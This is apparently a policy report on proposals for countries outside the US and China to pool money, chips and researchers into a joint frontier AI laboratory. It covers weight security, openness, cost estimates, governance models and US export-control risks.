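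Foreign-owned data centres create another security risk. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The act is for criminal investigations, so it is an unlikely way to obtain a whole model. The greater risk is that the owner's staff and software can reach machines that the tenant can't fully inspect. Newer processors can keep weights encrypted while the model runs, but the tenant must still trust the company that made the chip, usually Nvidia.

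A public data centre in a member country would be safer, and procurement rules may begin to favour such sites. According to CityNews, a draft of the Montreal summit statement would have treated Canadian companies like European ones in contracts for critical cloud and AI infrastructure. Canadian suppliers' own products also usually come with fewer American export restrictions.

### Protecting weights from theft

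In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | a professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | a criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
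| 4 | a leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | a leading state agency on a top priority | $1 billion |

Level 3 involves keeping weights on a few controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access and watching for dishonest employees. Level 5 needs isolated networks and specially designed hardware. Nevo and colleagues thought developers could not yet achieve Level 5, and would need years and help from national security agencies to do so.

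Developers have described security near the middle of the scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it listed more than 100 measures, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted it. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year called for about level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. No leading developer has shown publicly that it can keep out a state agency determined to steal its weights.

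A simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a trillion-parameter model, long enough for guards to notice. The same connection can carry around 170,000 words per second, enough for a research site but not for a popular chatbot.

This defence conflicts with distributed training, because even the newest version of DiLoCo needs a connection fast enough to copy the same weights out in a little over five hours. The project could inspect the traffic and allow only model updates through, but each site would still hold a full copy. If each site had a 5 percent chance of losing the weights each year, the chance that at least one of six sites would lose them is 26 percent. One well-guarded site is safer, but the members would again have to argue about which country hosts it.

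Partners spy on each other, so a joint project would need protection from its own members as well as from China and Russia. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that Britain's signals agency had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company, when both countries were in NATO and the EU. A member could try to steal the training recipe to build its own model, and the others would struggle to investigate a partner's government. An outside security team that reported to all the members would help, provided they let it inspect their staff and computers.

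### Open science or secrecy

Most of the European projects, including EUROPA, EFAI and Apertus, have chosen to be open. This helps them recruit, because academics want to publish and many dislike working on secret projects. It also makes cooperation simple, because a laboratory that publishes its weights does not need security clearances for the people who handle them. Neutral countries such as Switzerland and Austria would find an open project easier to join than a military one.

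Criminals and hostile intelligence agencies could use an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 for attacks. Armed forces would also hesitate to rely on a model whose weights their enemies could study for weaknesses. The case for secrecy would therefore grow stronger as a joint model improved, and the project would have to impose secrecy on people who had joined because they wanted openness.

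Galileo provides a free signal for everyone and a protected one for governments. A joint laboratory could make a similar compromise by publishing its basic research and older models while keeping its newest weights closed, perhaps for a year. Universities would complain about the delay. The delay would not make a dangerous model safe either, so the partners would need independent tests before each release and would have to agree in advance on who could stop it.

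Openness is the better choice for a model well behind the frontier. Better models are already available, including open Chinese ones, so secrecy would protect little and would drive away researchers. But a project that intends to catch up has to prepare for secrecy early, because secure buildings and clearances take years to arrange. It could start with open models and spend that time building one site to RAND's security level 4. It should tell researchers from their first day that some later work will be secret, so that those who would refuse such work can choose the open projects. Otherwise the laboratory could lose many of its staff just as its models became worth stealing.

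## The 2025 proposals to pool resources

Researchers and think tanks drew up the plans for a joint frontier model, most of them in 2025. No government has adopted one in full, whereas Galileo and AUKUS began with agreements between governments. A group of 29 authors proposed a partnership of states, another group proposed a company modelled on Airbus, and several organisations have called for an AI version of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals make a good case for sharing the cost of training but are weaker on where the chips and researchers would come from. They also differ on who should own the model and who should be able to use it.

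### The Blueprint's case for a partnership

Abecassis and colleagues published their *Blueprint* on November 24, 2025. They include Yoshua Bengio, academics from Oxford, Munich and Uppsala, and a former chief scientific adviser to India's government. They think a country without a frontier developer has two bad options. It can rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers could cut it off, copy its data or change the terms. Or it can hold back from using AI and risk letting its economy and armed forces fall behind. Seven months after publication, the suspension of Anthropic's models provided a brief but real example of a cut-off.

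The *Blueprint* compares four strategies and rates only a multinational partnership well on performance, sovereignty and cost. It adapts the comparison from Tan, Jackson and colleagues' *Airbus for AI* (2025), which also covered national laboratories and research consortia, including proposals for a CERN for AI, and rated neither as competitive with the frontier companies. The *Blueprint* leaves out both, although a partnership of states with shared research facilities looks a lot like a consortium.

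The argument has five premises. Pooled computers must be enough to train a frontier model, and leading researchers must be willing to come home. Members must be able to share data. Well-chosen research must make up for having fewer chips than the American companies. And customers must want reliable AI enough to buy it from a newcomer.

### What a leading model costs

Abecassis and colleagues start from Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Training it cost an estimated $480 million in hardware and electricity, not counting salaries. From 2016 to 2024, the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. If that continues, a leading run *n* years after 2025 will cost

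$480 million × 2.4ⁿ.

They project the cost of a leading cluster in the same way, from $3 billion in 2025 and a growth factor of 1.9.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Small changes in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost. With a growth factor of 3.5, which the Centre for Future Generations has cited for the cost of developing a frontier model, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own figure.

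The leading companies don't publish what their training runs cost, so outsiders can't check the 2026 projection directly. The companies' overall spending suggests the projection is more likely to be too low than too high. The *Blueprint* put American companies' expected AI infrastructure spending at over $300 billion in 2025, and five of those companies expected capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026. But much of that money pays for serving users, so total spending is weak evidence of what training costs.

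Mistral Large 4 is a better example of what a smaller budget can buy. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 per processor for its site near Paris. At that price, the 3,800 processors that trained Large 4 would cost about $230 million, or 4% of the projected price of a leading cluster in 2026. The model probably scores about half as high as the best American one.

Both rows of the table also leave out experiments, failed runs, staff and the next model. Abecassis and colleagues say the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, but they give no total for the programme.

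### Whether the partners have enough compute

The *Blueprint* lists Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 GPUs; France's planned Alice Recoque machine; and five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The authors think this capacity, with other computers within reach, would probably be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably require significantly more investment.

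At a rental price of €2 per GPU-hour, the $1.1 billion projected for a leading training run in 2026 would buy about 500 million GPU-hours. Jupiter would need almost two and a half years to supply them, even with no other users. The seven governments behind the EFAI laboratory are considering the same number of hours, but spread over five years and many research teams.

The partners did not have enough public compute for a leading training run in 2026. A finished gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply the required chip-hours in about seven months, but the first sites may not open until late 2028, and by then a leading run would cost almost six times as much. The partners could still have enough compute if governments reserved one or two of the largest sites for a single project. Europe's total chip count does not show that they would, because most of those chips have other users.

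The plan also relies on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues write in their notes that computing power in practice means American GPUs and that their plan assumes continued access to them. In the main text they warn against renting computers from foreign owners, who could cut the partnership off. Buying chips would remove that risk but still leave the partnership exposed to American export controls.

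They suggest investing in domestic chip-making to reduce this dependence, and expect advanced AI to speed up progress in the rest of the supply chain. Neither would help soon. They say that rebuilding American chip-making, their own example, took more than $500 billion over 20 years.

### Who the 87 researchers are

The *Blueprint*'s best-known statistic is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The *Blueprint* used the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

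The count therefore excludes only people who both come from and work in the United States or China. A researcher from Lyon who has worked in California since 1995 counts, and so does an American who teaches at Oxford. The *Blueprint* does not report how many of the 87 live in the United States, which a recruiter would need to know.

Ben Harack, a co-author, made a stronger claim in *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, an interview with Oxford's politics department (DPIR). He said that more than 80 percent of top AI researchers "hail from these countries", meaning the mid-sized economies that might work together. The count does not show that, because it could include Americans working abroad, as well as Russians and Iranians, whose governments would not be members.

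Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model in 2027. They accumulate over a career, so they favour older researchers. They also reflect published ideas more than skill at keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one training run. Engineers with that skill often publish little because their employers keep the methods secret.

The statistic does show that the United States depends heavily on foreign-born talent, some of whom might leave for a good enough offer. To attract them, Abecassis and colleagues propose high salaries, large computers and a project with a public purpose. But they mention that Meta, despite having plenty of chips and data, has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it has too few leading researchers. If Meta can't hire enough of them, a new public laboratory will find it very difficult to do so.

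Pay and hiring rules would matter a lot. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the EU's AI Office, which struggled to attract top technical staff, with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which quickly got past the usual government restrictions. The British example is encouraging, although testing models takes a much smaller team than training them.

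### Data, research bets and reliability

The premise about data is the strongest of the five, because members can split the cost of expert labelling. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that companies will share private data in return for preferential access to the model. This may work for a licensed model, but a carmaker would have little reason to share its crash-test records if its competitors could download the model for free.

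They expect further progress, for example in reasoning, to need new algorithms as well as more chips. A partnership without shareholders could look for those algorithms patiently. They cite Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

This conflicts with another part of their argument. They argue that countries can't rely on following the leaders a few months behind, because the high fixed costs of frontier AI give the largest developers a growing advantage. If that advantage is so strong, it would also hold back a partnership with fewer chips. If clever methods can overcome it, a single well-run company might not need a partnership. The argument for pooling is strongest if Mistral is too small to compete alone but several countries together are large enough. That may be true, but they don't show that it is.

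The proposed partnership would test new ideas in many small exploratory projects and also carry out a few large training runs, in which engineering would account for most of the cost. EFAI has adopted the exploratory part of this plan but not the large runs.

The last premise is that hospitals, banks and factories want AI they can control and trust, and that American companies have not met this demand. Some evidence supports this. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations are 26 percent more likely to adopt AI if they trust it, and Mistral and Cohere both sell to customers who want control over their models. But consumers have mostly chosen the market leader. According to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4 percent even in France.

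"Reliable" can mean that a supplier won't cut off access or that a model makes few mistakes. A joint laboratory could protect customers from a cutoff almost at once by giving them the weights. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model makes few mistakes, and American companies are working on that problem with more money. Governments could create some demand themselves. Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal procurement, in which countries promise to buy from each other's suppliers, so that a new developer has customers and revenue it can borrow against.

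### What the Blueprint leaves to its founders

Drawing on projects such as CERN, Airbus and the ITER fusion reactor, Abecassis and colleagues recommend five design features:

1. a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, with other work spread among the partners
2. contributions in money, computing power, data or staff, with a fair return for each member
3. a commitment to responsible AI, partly to attract researchers
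4. appointed managers who can decide quickly, under the oversight of member states
5. research bets that don't depend on matching the largest companies' scale.

The proposals also call for the founding agreement to cover trade secrets that members develop together, which is sensible because patents protect little of AI. But the founders would have to decide how members vote, where the facilities go and how much the programme costs. They would also have to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for members, or release it openly.

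Twenty-nine authors from many countries can reasonably leave such choices to governments, but these choices are the hard part, as France and Germany found with their joint fighter jet. If a partnership has fewer facilities than members, some governments will have to explain to voters why the jobs went abroad.

### A company modelled on Airbus

On September 1, 2025, Public AI, in *An Airbus for AI*, promoted a plan for "an international, public-private frontier lab". In the policy brief behind it, Tan and colleagues call the laboratory the Public AI Company. Each country would choose a national member, which could be a company such as Mistral or Cohere or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The members would train base models together, share computers, and sell access under one brand through "one API, not twenty". (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.)

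Each national member would then adapt the base model to its own languages, run it in local data centres and own the adapted version. Tan and colleagues compare these members to national airlines, which fly the same Airbus planes under different flags.

The brief does not commit the company to giving its models away. It describes open source as a way of producing software, not a business model, and says the company should earn money. In the Taipei Times two months later, Taylor and Tan described a laboratory that would make its base models freely available, like a public utility. The company could give its models away and still earn money by charging to run them, but it would then compete on price with any cloud provider that downloaded them.

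Tan and colleagues propose starting with a very small pilot. They estimate that ten people could build a first version on existing open models in three months, using about 100,000 GPU-hours worth around $150,000. They think existing open models are already good enough, so a $2 billion training run would be the wrong first step. The Public AI Inference Utility, which serves Switzerland's Apertus model, resembles this pilot and was running within weeks of the brief's publication. Such a pilot can test whether people will use the service, but a frontier training run in 2026 would need about 5,000 times as many GPU-hours.

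The proposed rules for the company address some of the problems that ruined the Franco-German fighter. The company would begin with two to four laboratories, let managers make commercial decisions and have no permanent national quotas. It would also have clear milestones and a planned shutdown if it failed to meet them. But Airbus itself gave each country its own part of the plane, and governments may not pay for years without something similar.

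They also suggest that countries could run their national members as public utilities. A regulator lets a water company charge enough to recover what it spends on pipes, plus a fixed return. Suppose an AI utility spends €3 billion on a cluster, recovers the cost over three years and is allowed a 6 percent return. In the first year, its customers would have to pay €1 billion for the cluster and €180 million for the return, plus running costs. A water company can collect such charges because its customers have no other supplier, but the AI utility's customers could switch to an American model, so taxpayers would probably have to cover the shortfall.

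The brief's account of the market has not held up well. It said that most private companies were giving up pre-training and that investment in frontier models was beginning to dry up, which would leave an opening for a joint project. In 2026, Mistral trained a model with about a trillion parameters and Cohere set out to raise up to C$7 billion. Both companies are on the brief's list of possible members and now have more to lose by joining.

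### How CERN works

Under CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member pays according to its national income, averaged over three years, and the council of member states updates the scale every three years. Countries that join late also contribute to what earlier members spent on equipment, which reduces the earlier members' bills.

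CERN's 25 member states owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs (about €1.3 billion) in 2026, according to its list of contributions. Germany pays 252 million francs, Britain 186 million and France 160 million, together nearly half the total. Estonia pays about 2 million.

Germany and Estonia each have one vote on CERN's council. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. The 17 members that pay least, who together contribute 23 percent of the total, could therefore pass a budget against the wishes of the other eight. In practice this does not happen, because the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Each country sends one delegate from its government and one who represents its scientists. The director-general runs the laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

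The convention also forbids work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. The members lose little by publishing, because nobody can sell knowledge about particles. A rival that reads CERN's papers still has to build its own accelerator, whereas publishing an AI model's weights gives rivals the model itself.

### Proposals for a CERN for AI

The idea of a CERN for AI is older than the other two. In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the European research associations CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for about €100 billion of public money over six years, or about €16.7 billion a year, which they put at 12 times CERN's yearly budget. They wanted a central laboratory with large computers, where researchers from across Europe would work for a time before returning home.

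The version by Petropoulos and colleagues is smaller and much more detailed. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is more than the *Blueprint*'s projected price for a leading cluster in 2028. The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. In-house teams would handle sensitive projects at a secure central site, while universities and companies in many countries worked on the rest. This would give more countries a share of the research while keeping together the work that needs a single site.

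The proposed institution would differ from CERN by tying votes partly to how much each country invested and by requiring a large majority of the weighted votes for major decisions. If an institution had CERN's members, fully weighted votes and a two-thirds threshold, Germany, Britain and France could together block any major decision. At CERN itself, they would need six more countries to do so. Large contributors would like this change, but small ones might see little reason to join.

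The institution would also restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. At first it would release them to everyone. When that became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and only let users query the models over a network. An expert board would advise on each change, and the government representatives would approve the most important ones.

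Petropoulos and colleagues prefer an EU "joint undertaking", EuroHPC's legal form, because it is quicker to set up than a treaty. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos, who co-wrote the *Blueprint*, and Irgens call for an international treaty, purely public funding and independence from the European Commission. They object to the Commission describing its gigafactories and a set of research grants as "akin to" a CERN for AI. They are right that several data centres are not equivalent to a laboratory. But a treaty could take years to negotiate and ratify, and purely public funding would rule out most of the money that EFAI has raised so far.

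### Who would own, use and control the model

| | Blueprint | Airbus for AI | CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | founders decide | shared base models are open; each national member owns its adapted version | a public institution that member states control |
| Users | members have guaranteed access, probably through licences | anyone can use the base models | anyone at first, then licensed companies, then only users of a hosted service |
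| Decisions | managers under member states' oversight; voting rules not settled | managers guided by customers; legal structure not settled | governments decide strategy, with partly weighted votes; an executive director runs daily work |
| Budget | no total | about $150,000 for a pilot; no total | €30–35 billion over three years |

The differences between the proposals would matter most if a project succeeded. Suppose it trained a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. The Airbus-style company would have promised free base models, so it would have to break that promise or release the model to everyone, including criminals. The CERN-style institution could keep the weights and offer a hosted service, but members would then depend on the country where the servers were. The founders of the *Blueprint*'s project would need to have decided in advance what to do with such a model. The *Blueprint*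 argues that a group of countries is less likely than a single state to withhold a model from everyone else, because its members have different interests. Those different interests could also make it hard for them to agree to withhold a dangerous model.

### Objections and replies

Tan and colleagues think a research consortium has the wrong incentives for making a product. They expect it to divide a fixed budget among 20 research agendas and have little access to private capital, which is how they describe OpenEuroLLM. Petropoulos and colleagues partly address this by proposing in-house teams, licence income and possibly a product team. Hoos and Irgens would reject more private capital in any case, because they want to protect the laboratory's decisions from private interests. These groups disagree about what the laboratory is for, and a coalition would have to settle that before choosing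 a director.

Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, accepts that a country would need its own frontier model if the frontier mattered enough and the United States were unreliable enough. Leicht doubts that these conditions hold, though evidence for both has been growing. In Leicht's view, a country that wants full independence should "compete on what we know to work", which means scale. This is a strong objection to the *Blueprint*'s research bets. The *Blueprint* replies that more scale is not guaranteed to be enough or to be the most efficient choice. That is true, but a coalition would take a large risk by depending on the American companies being wrong.

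Other critics would rather bargain with a great power than build a rival model. Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent path for many middle powers. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects the gap with the frontier to grow and suggests that middle powers offer data centres and industrial inputs in exchange for access. The *Blueprint* responds that it is trying to solve the problem of access that depends on another government's goodwill.

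A joint project might also provoke Washington. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium as evidence that it need not. This group of supercomputing centres and laboratories, some of them American, cooperates on very large models for science. But a commercially successful joint model would threaten American companies' sales, which a scientific consortium with American members does not.

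The *Blueprint*'s most frequent reply is that the money would not be wasted even if the project failed, because members would still have trained researchers, useful data and new computers. In the interview with DPIR, Harack said that domestic AI industries would benefit even if the collaboration dissolved. This is plausible for the countries that host the facilities, just as France could reuse much of the research from the joint fighter. A country that had mainly sent money would keep fewer of these benefits, and every member would lose the guaranteed access that was the reason for joining.

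## A 500-billion-dollar plan for a joint laboratory

Anton Leicht thinks a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than ten times the budget of the most detailed plan for a CERN for AI. Leicht published that figure in "The Moonshot" in June 2026, days after the US order that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. The essay is meant both for readers who may want to send it to their ministers as a plan and for those who will see it as a demonstration of why no government would try. Leicht mostly takes the second view and expects that "none of this will happen", but still works out who would join, who would run the laboratory and what it would have to buy.

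### The members, the company and the envoys

Leicht gives two reasons for a coalition. Private investors outside the United States could not fund a project of this size, so governments would have to, and no single government could afford it. The US government might also object, and a coalition could withstand threats over trade or defence better than one country could.

The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has by far the largest economy of the three, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia are good places for data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add a lot, but Leicht doubts they would join, because they depend on American security guarantees and still have fairly good relations with Washington. They could join later at a higher price. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of members, without full voting rights.

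The laboratory would look like an American AI company. A small group of founders, chosen for their research judgement and ability to build large organisations, would run it with as little interference as possible. It would buy teams, data and intellectual property from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but would not keep their structures or brands, which Leicht thinks top researchers associate with failure. The members would own the company and could later sell part of it to private investors.

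Each member would also appoint a "project czar", an official of roughly ministerial rank with a team of AI policy experts. The czars would explain the governments' demands to the founders and report back what the founders need, but would have no part in the technical work. Leicht models their teams on the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

This is a sensible way to keep seven finance ministries from arguing about training methods, but the czars would still have to settle the usual quarrels. Leicht expects hard negotiations over where to base the company and would spread it over several cities, partly to share the jobs and tax revenue. If Germany's czar wanted the next data centre in Saxony and the founders wanted it in Quebec, the essay provides no voting rule to decide between them. Governments paying tens of billions of dollars each would press harder for a share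 of the work than they did over the joint fighter.

### The budget

Leicht's figures add up to $486 billion to $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years, $ billion | What the figure is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class processors, with a premium for inexperience |
| Rented compute until those are ready | 25 | current rental prices and the use of public supercomputers |
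| Buying existing firms | 25 | roughly half the sector at mid-2026 valuations |
| Staff | 65 | a guess at pay for about 3,150 people |
| Energy and grid | 13 | 3 for electricity, 10 for power stations and grid connections |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | a guess for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | a guess |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Leicht presents all of these as rough estimates and warns that the chip and data-centre numbers "might be off by a lot". The chip budget alone is about 14 times the *Blueprint*'s projection for a leading cluster in 2028, because it covers everything a leading company would build in four years, including chips to run its own AI agents.

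Some of the smaller figures are inconsistent or out of date. The staff budget is given as $65 billion, but its four parts add up to $62.5 billion. One part is $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, which would total only $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. The $25 billion for existing firms is now too low, because Cohere and Mistral alone are together valued at about $50 billion.

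The $3 billion for electricity would last about a year once the project reached full size. Epoch AI's model of an American data centre assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and use at 71 percent of capacity. On those assumptions, electricity for 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity would cost $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year, and prices are higher in most of Europe. Because the chips would arrive gradually, the shortfall would probably be only a few billion dollars.

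The $80 billion for political compensation is the second-largest figure and the least certain. Leicht calls it a package of bribes. It would pay for lower electricity bills, subsidies for energy-intensive industry, payments to towns with data centres, and dividends for people who lose out from AI. That is about $155 over four years for each of the roughly 520 million residents of the EU, Canada and Australia. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep voters patient, but governments have spent much more to shield them from high energy prices.

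### The largest figure against 2026 prices

Leicht expects the 3 million processors to need 5 to 6 gigawatts, so chips and data centres would cost $50 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt. That is at or above the highest recent estimates.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, including land, power and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. At that price, 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, estimated the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

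Estimates from outside the supply chain are lower. In October the research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's newest system costs $39.5 billion per gigawatt, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $39 billion per gigawatt of total power if cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. At Bernstein's price the project would spend $198 billion to $237 billion, and the whole budget would fall to between $409 billion and $448 billion. A new buyer would probably pay more than an established one, as Leicht assumes, so $275 billion is plausible but somewhat cautious.

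Leicht assumed that the project would need about as much compute as one American laboratory had already scheduled, with less for serving customers and perhaps more for research. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing now allow a second check of the estimate against such a laboratory's commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, between October 2026 and the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year.

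Not all of it will go to research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at least two-thirds went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If that share held, Anthropic would spend about $70 billion a year on the kind of work the joint laboratory would do. Leicht's two compute lines total $75 billion to $81 billion a year, which is close for a figure that Leicht calls a guess. Anthropic's research share may fall, though, as it gains customers.

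In the six months before it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic spent less than a quarter as much on compute as Leicht's laboratory would in the same time. A coalition that only wanted to match Fable 5 could therefore spend much less. But it would need two years to produce the model, and by then American companies would be using the computing capacity they are ordering now. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, and that it has signed about $245 billion more since.

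The comparison changes quickly as rental deals grow. Leicht based the interim compute figure partly on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic had agreed to pay for an xAI cluster, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May. The $25 billion would have covered that rent for 20 months. Anthropic has since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, which the same money would cover for about eight months.

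In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes a podcast, Leicht estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the plan's cost. By that estimate, the plan would cost about $600 billion in December 2026.

### Who would pay

The essay does not specify each member's share of the $500 billion. The table shows what each would owe if they split it in proportion to GDP, using rounded figures for 2025.

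| | GDP, $ trillion | Share with three members, $ billion | Share with all six, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21.0 | 418 | 297 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 46 | 33 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 36 | 25 |
| Japan | 4.3 | | 61 |
| Britain | 4.0 | | 57 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | | 27 |

With three members, each would pay about 0.5 percent of its GDP a year for four years. Canada would pay $46 billion in total, about 40 times what it has promised Cohere. Germany produces nearly a quarter of the EU's GDP, so its share would be about $100 billion, or $25 billion a year, which is roughly 80 times what it pays CERN annually.

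Rich countries can borrow such sums. Germany's share would be about a sixth of the €500 billion infrastructure fund it approved in 2025. But the EU is one payer in the table, and it has no fund of this size. Brookings notes that the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state, that new EU revenue also needs national ratification, and that opponents would probably go to court to challenge common borrowing for a new purpose. The most plausible European and national instruments could provide tens of billions. If a few large states paid the EU's $418 billion instead, they would also want the votes and the data centres.

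### Buying chips from a country that can refuse

Every plausible supplier of 3 million leading processors is subject to American export controls. Leicht thinks it would be odd for an administration that had just restricted a frontier model to keep allowing chip sales to a project that openly aimed to build another one. Blocking the sales would cost American chip companies little at first, since American customers would buy the processors instead.

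The United States does let some advanced chips go to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) agreed to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Leicht thinks allies could still be refused chips, because one American reason for selling to China is to keep Chinese companies from developing their own. Europe has no comparable chip industry to discourage, so the United States would risk less by refusing to sell to it.

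The newest rule is fairly favourable to allies. On November 16, 2026, BIS tightened its controls on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repealed the Biden-era caps on chip exports that it had dropped in 2025. Data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, but they need a licence if they will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China or other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

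But the rule also extends American control over chips that foreigners already own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule puts duties on companies outside the United States that operate the chips after export, which appears to expand the powers BIS claims. Those duties currently concern Chinese customers, but a later rule could use the same method to forbid owners from training a model above a certain size, and a laboratory that ignored that rule would get no more chips.

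Designing their own processors would not in itself exempt members from the rule, which also covers advanced chips that other companies design and contract manufacturers produce, anywhere in the world, unless the designer has the right status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that designers based in most allied countries can qualify. A European processor made in Taiwan would still depend on the United States not changing which countries are eligible.

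Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration drafted a rule that would have required buyers in any country, including allies, to invest in the United States if they ordered 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300-class chips, according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Leicht's project needs 15 times that many. The government withdrew the draft, but a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that a country's ability to train a frontier model might come to depend on White House approval.

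### The threat to withhold chip-making machines

Under Leicht's proposed "coercion shield", members would withhold supplies that the American chip industry needs if Washington stopped chip sales to the project. The main supplies would be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Members would also withhold raw materials and, if South Korea joined, could add high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

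The threat is partly meant for Nvidia, which can't sell processors if its manufacturers lack machines and memory. Nvidia also likes having many customers, because a few giant buyers can push down its prices. Leicht hopes the company would therefore lobby for the project, and it has had far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic has. The members would ask only for permission to keep buying chips. If American officials thought the project would fail like earlier European efforts, allowing the sales would be the easy choice. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that most of the chips might already be running by the time the project looked serious.

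The plan is clever, but it depends on Nvidia having 3 million processors to spare and keeping its influence, neither of which is certain. The project also has to look weak to American officials but strong enough to attract $500 billion and the world's best researchers.

The Dutch government, not the coalition, licenses ASML's exports, and it has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, largely because of American pressure. The EU could in principle restrict exports under its 2023 anti-coercion law, and the Netherlands alone could not veto this because a qualified majority of member states can trigger the law. But that procedure takes months, and the other members would be asking the Dutch to put their most valuable company at risk for a laboratory that might be abroad, in Munich or Montreal.

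ASML also depends on American parts, since it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. US rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology, according to Brookings. Washington can use these powers to block ASML's deliveries but not to compel them. If the Dutch stopped shipments to American suppliers, the United States could block shipments of the light sources, leaving ASML unable to build new machines for anyone.

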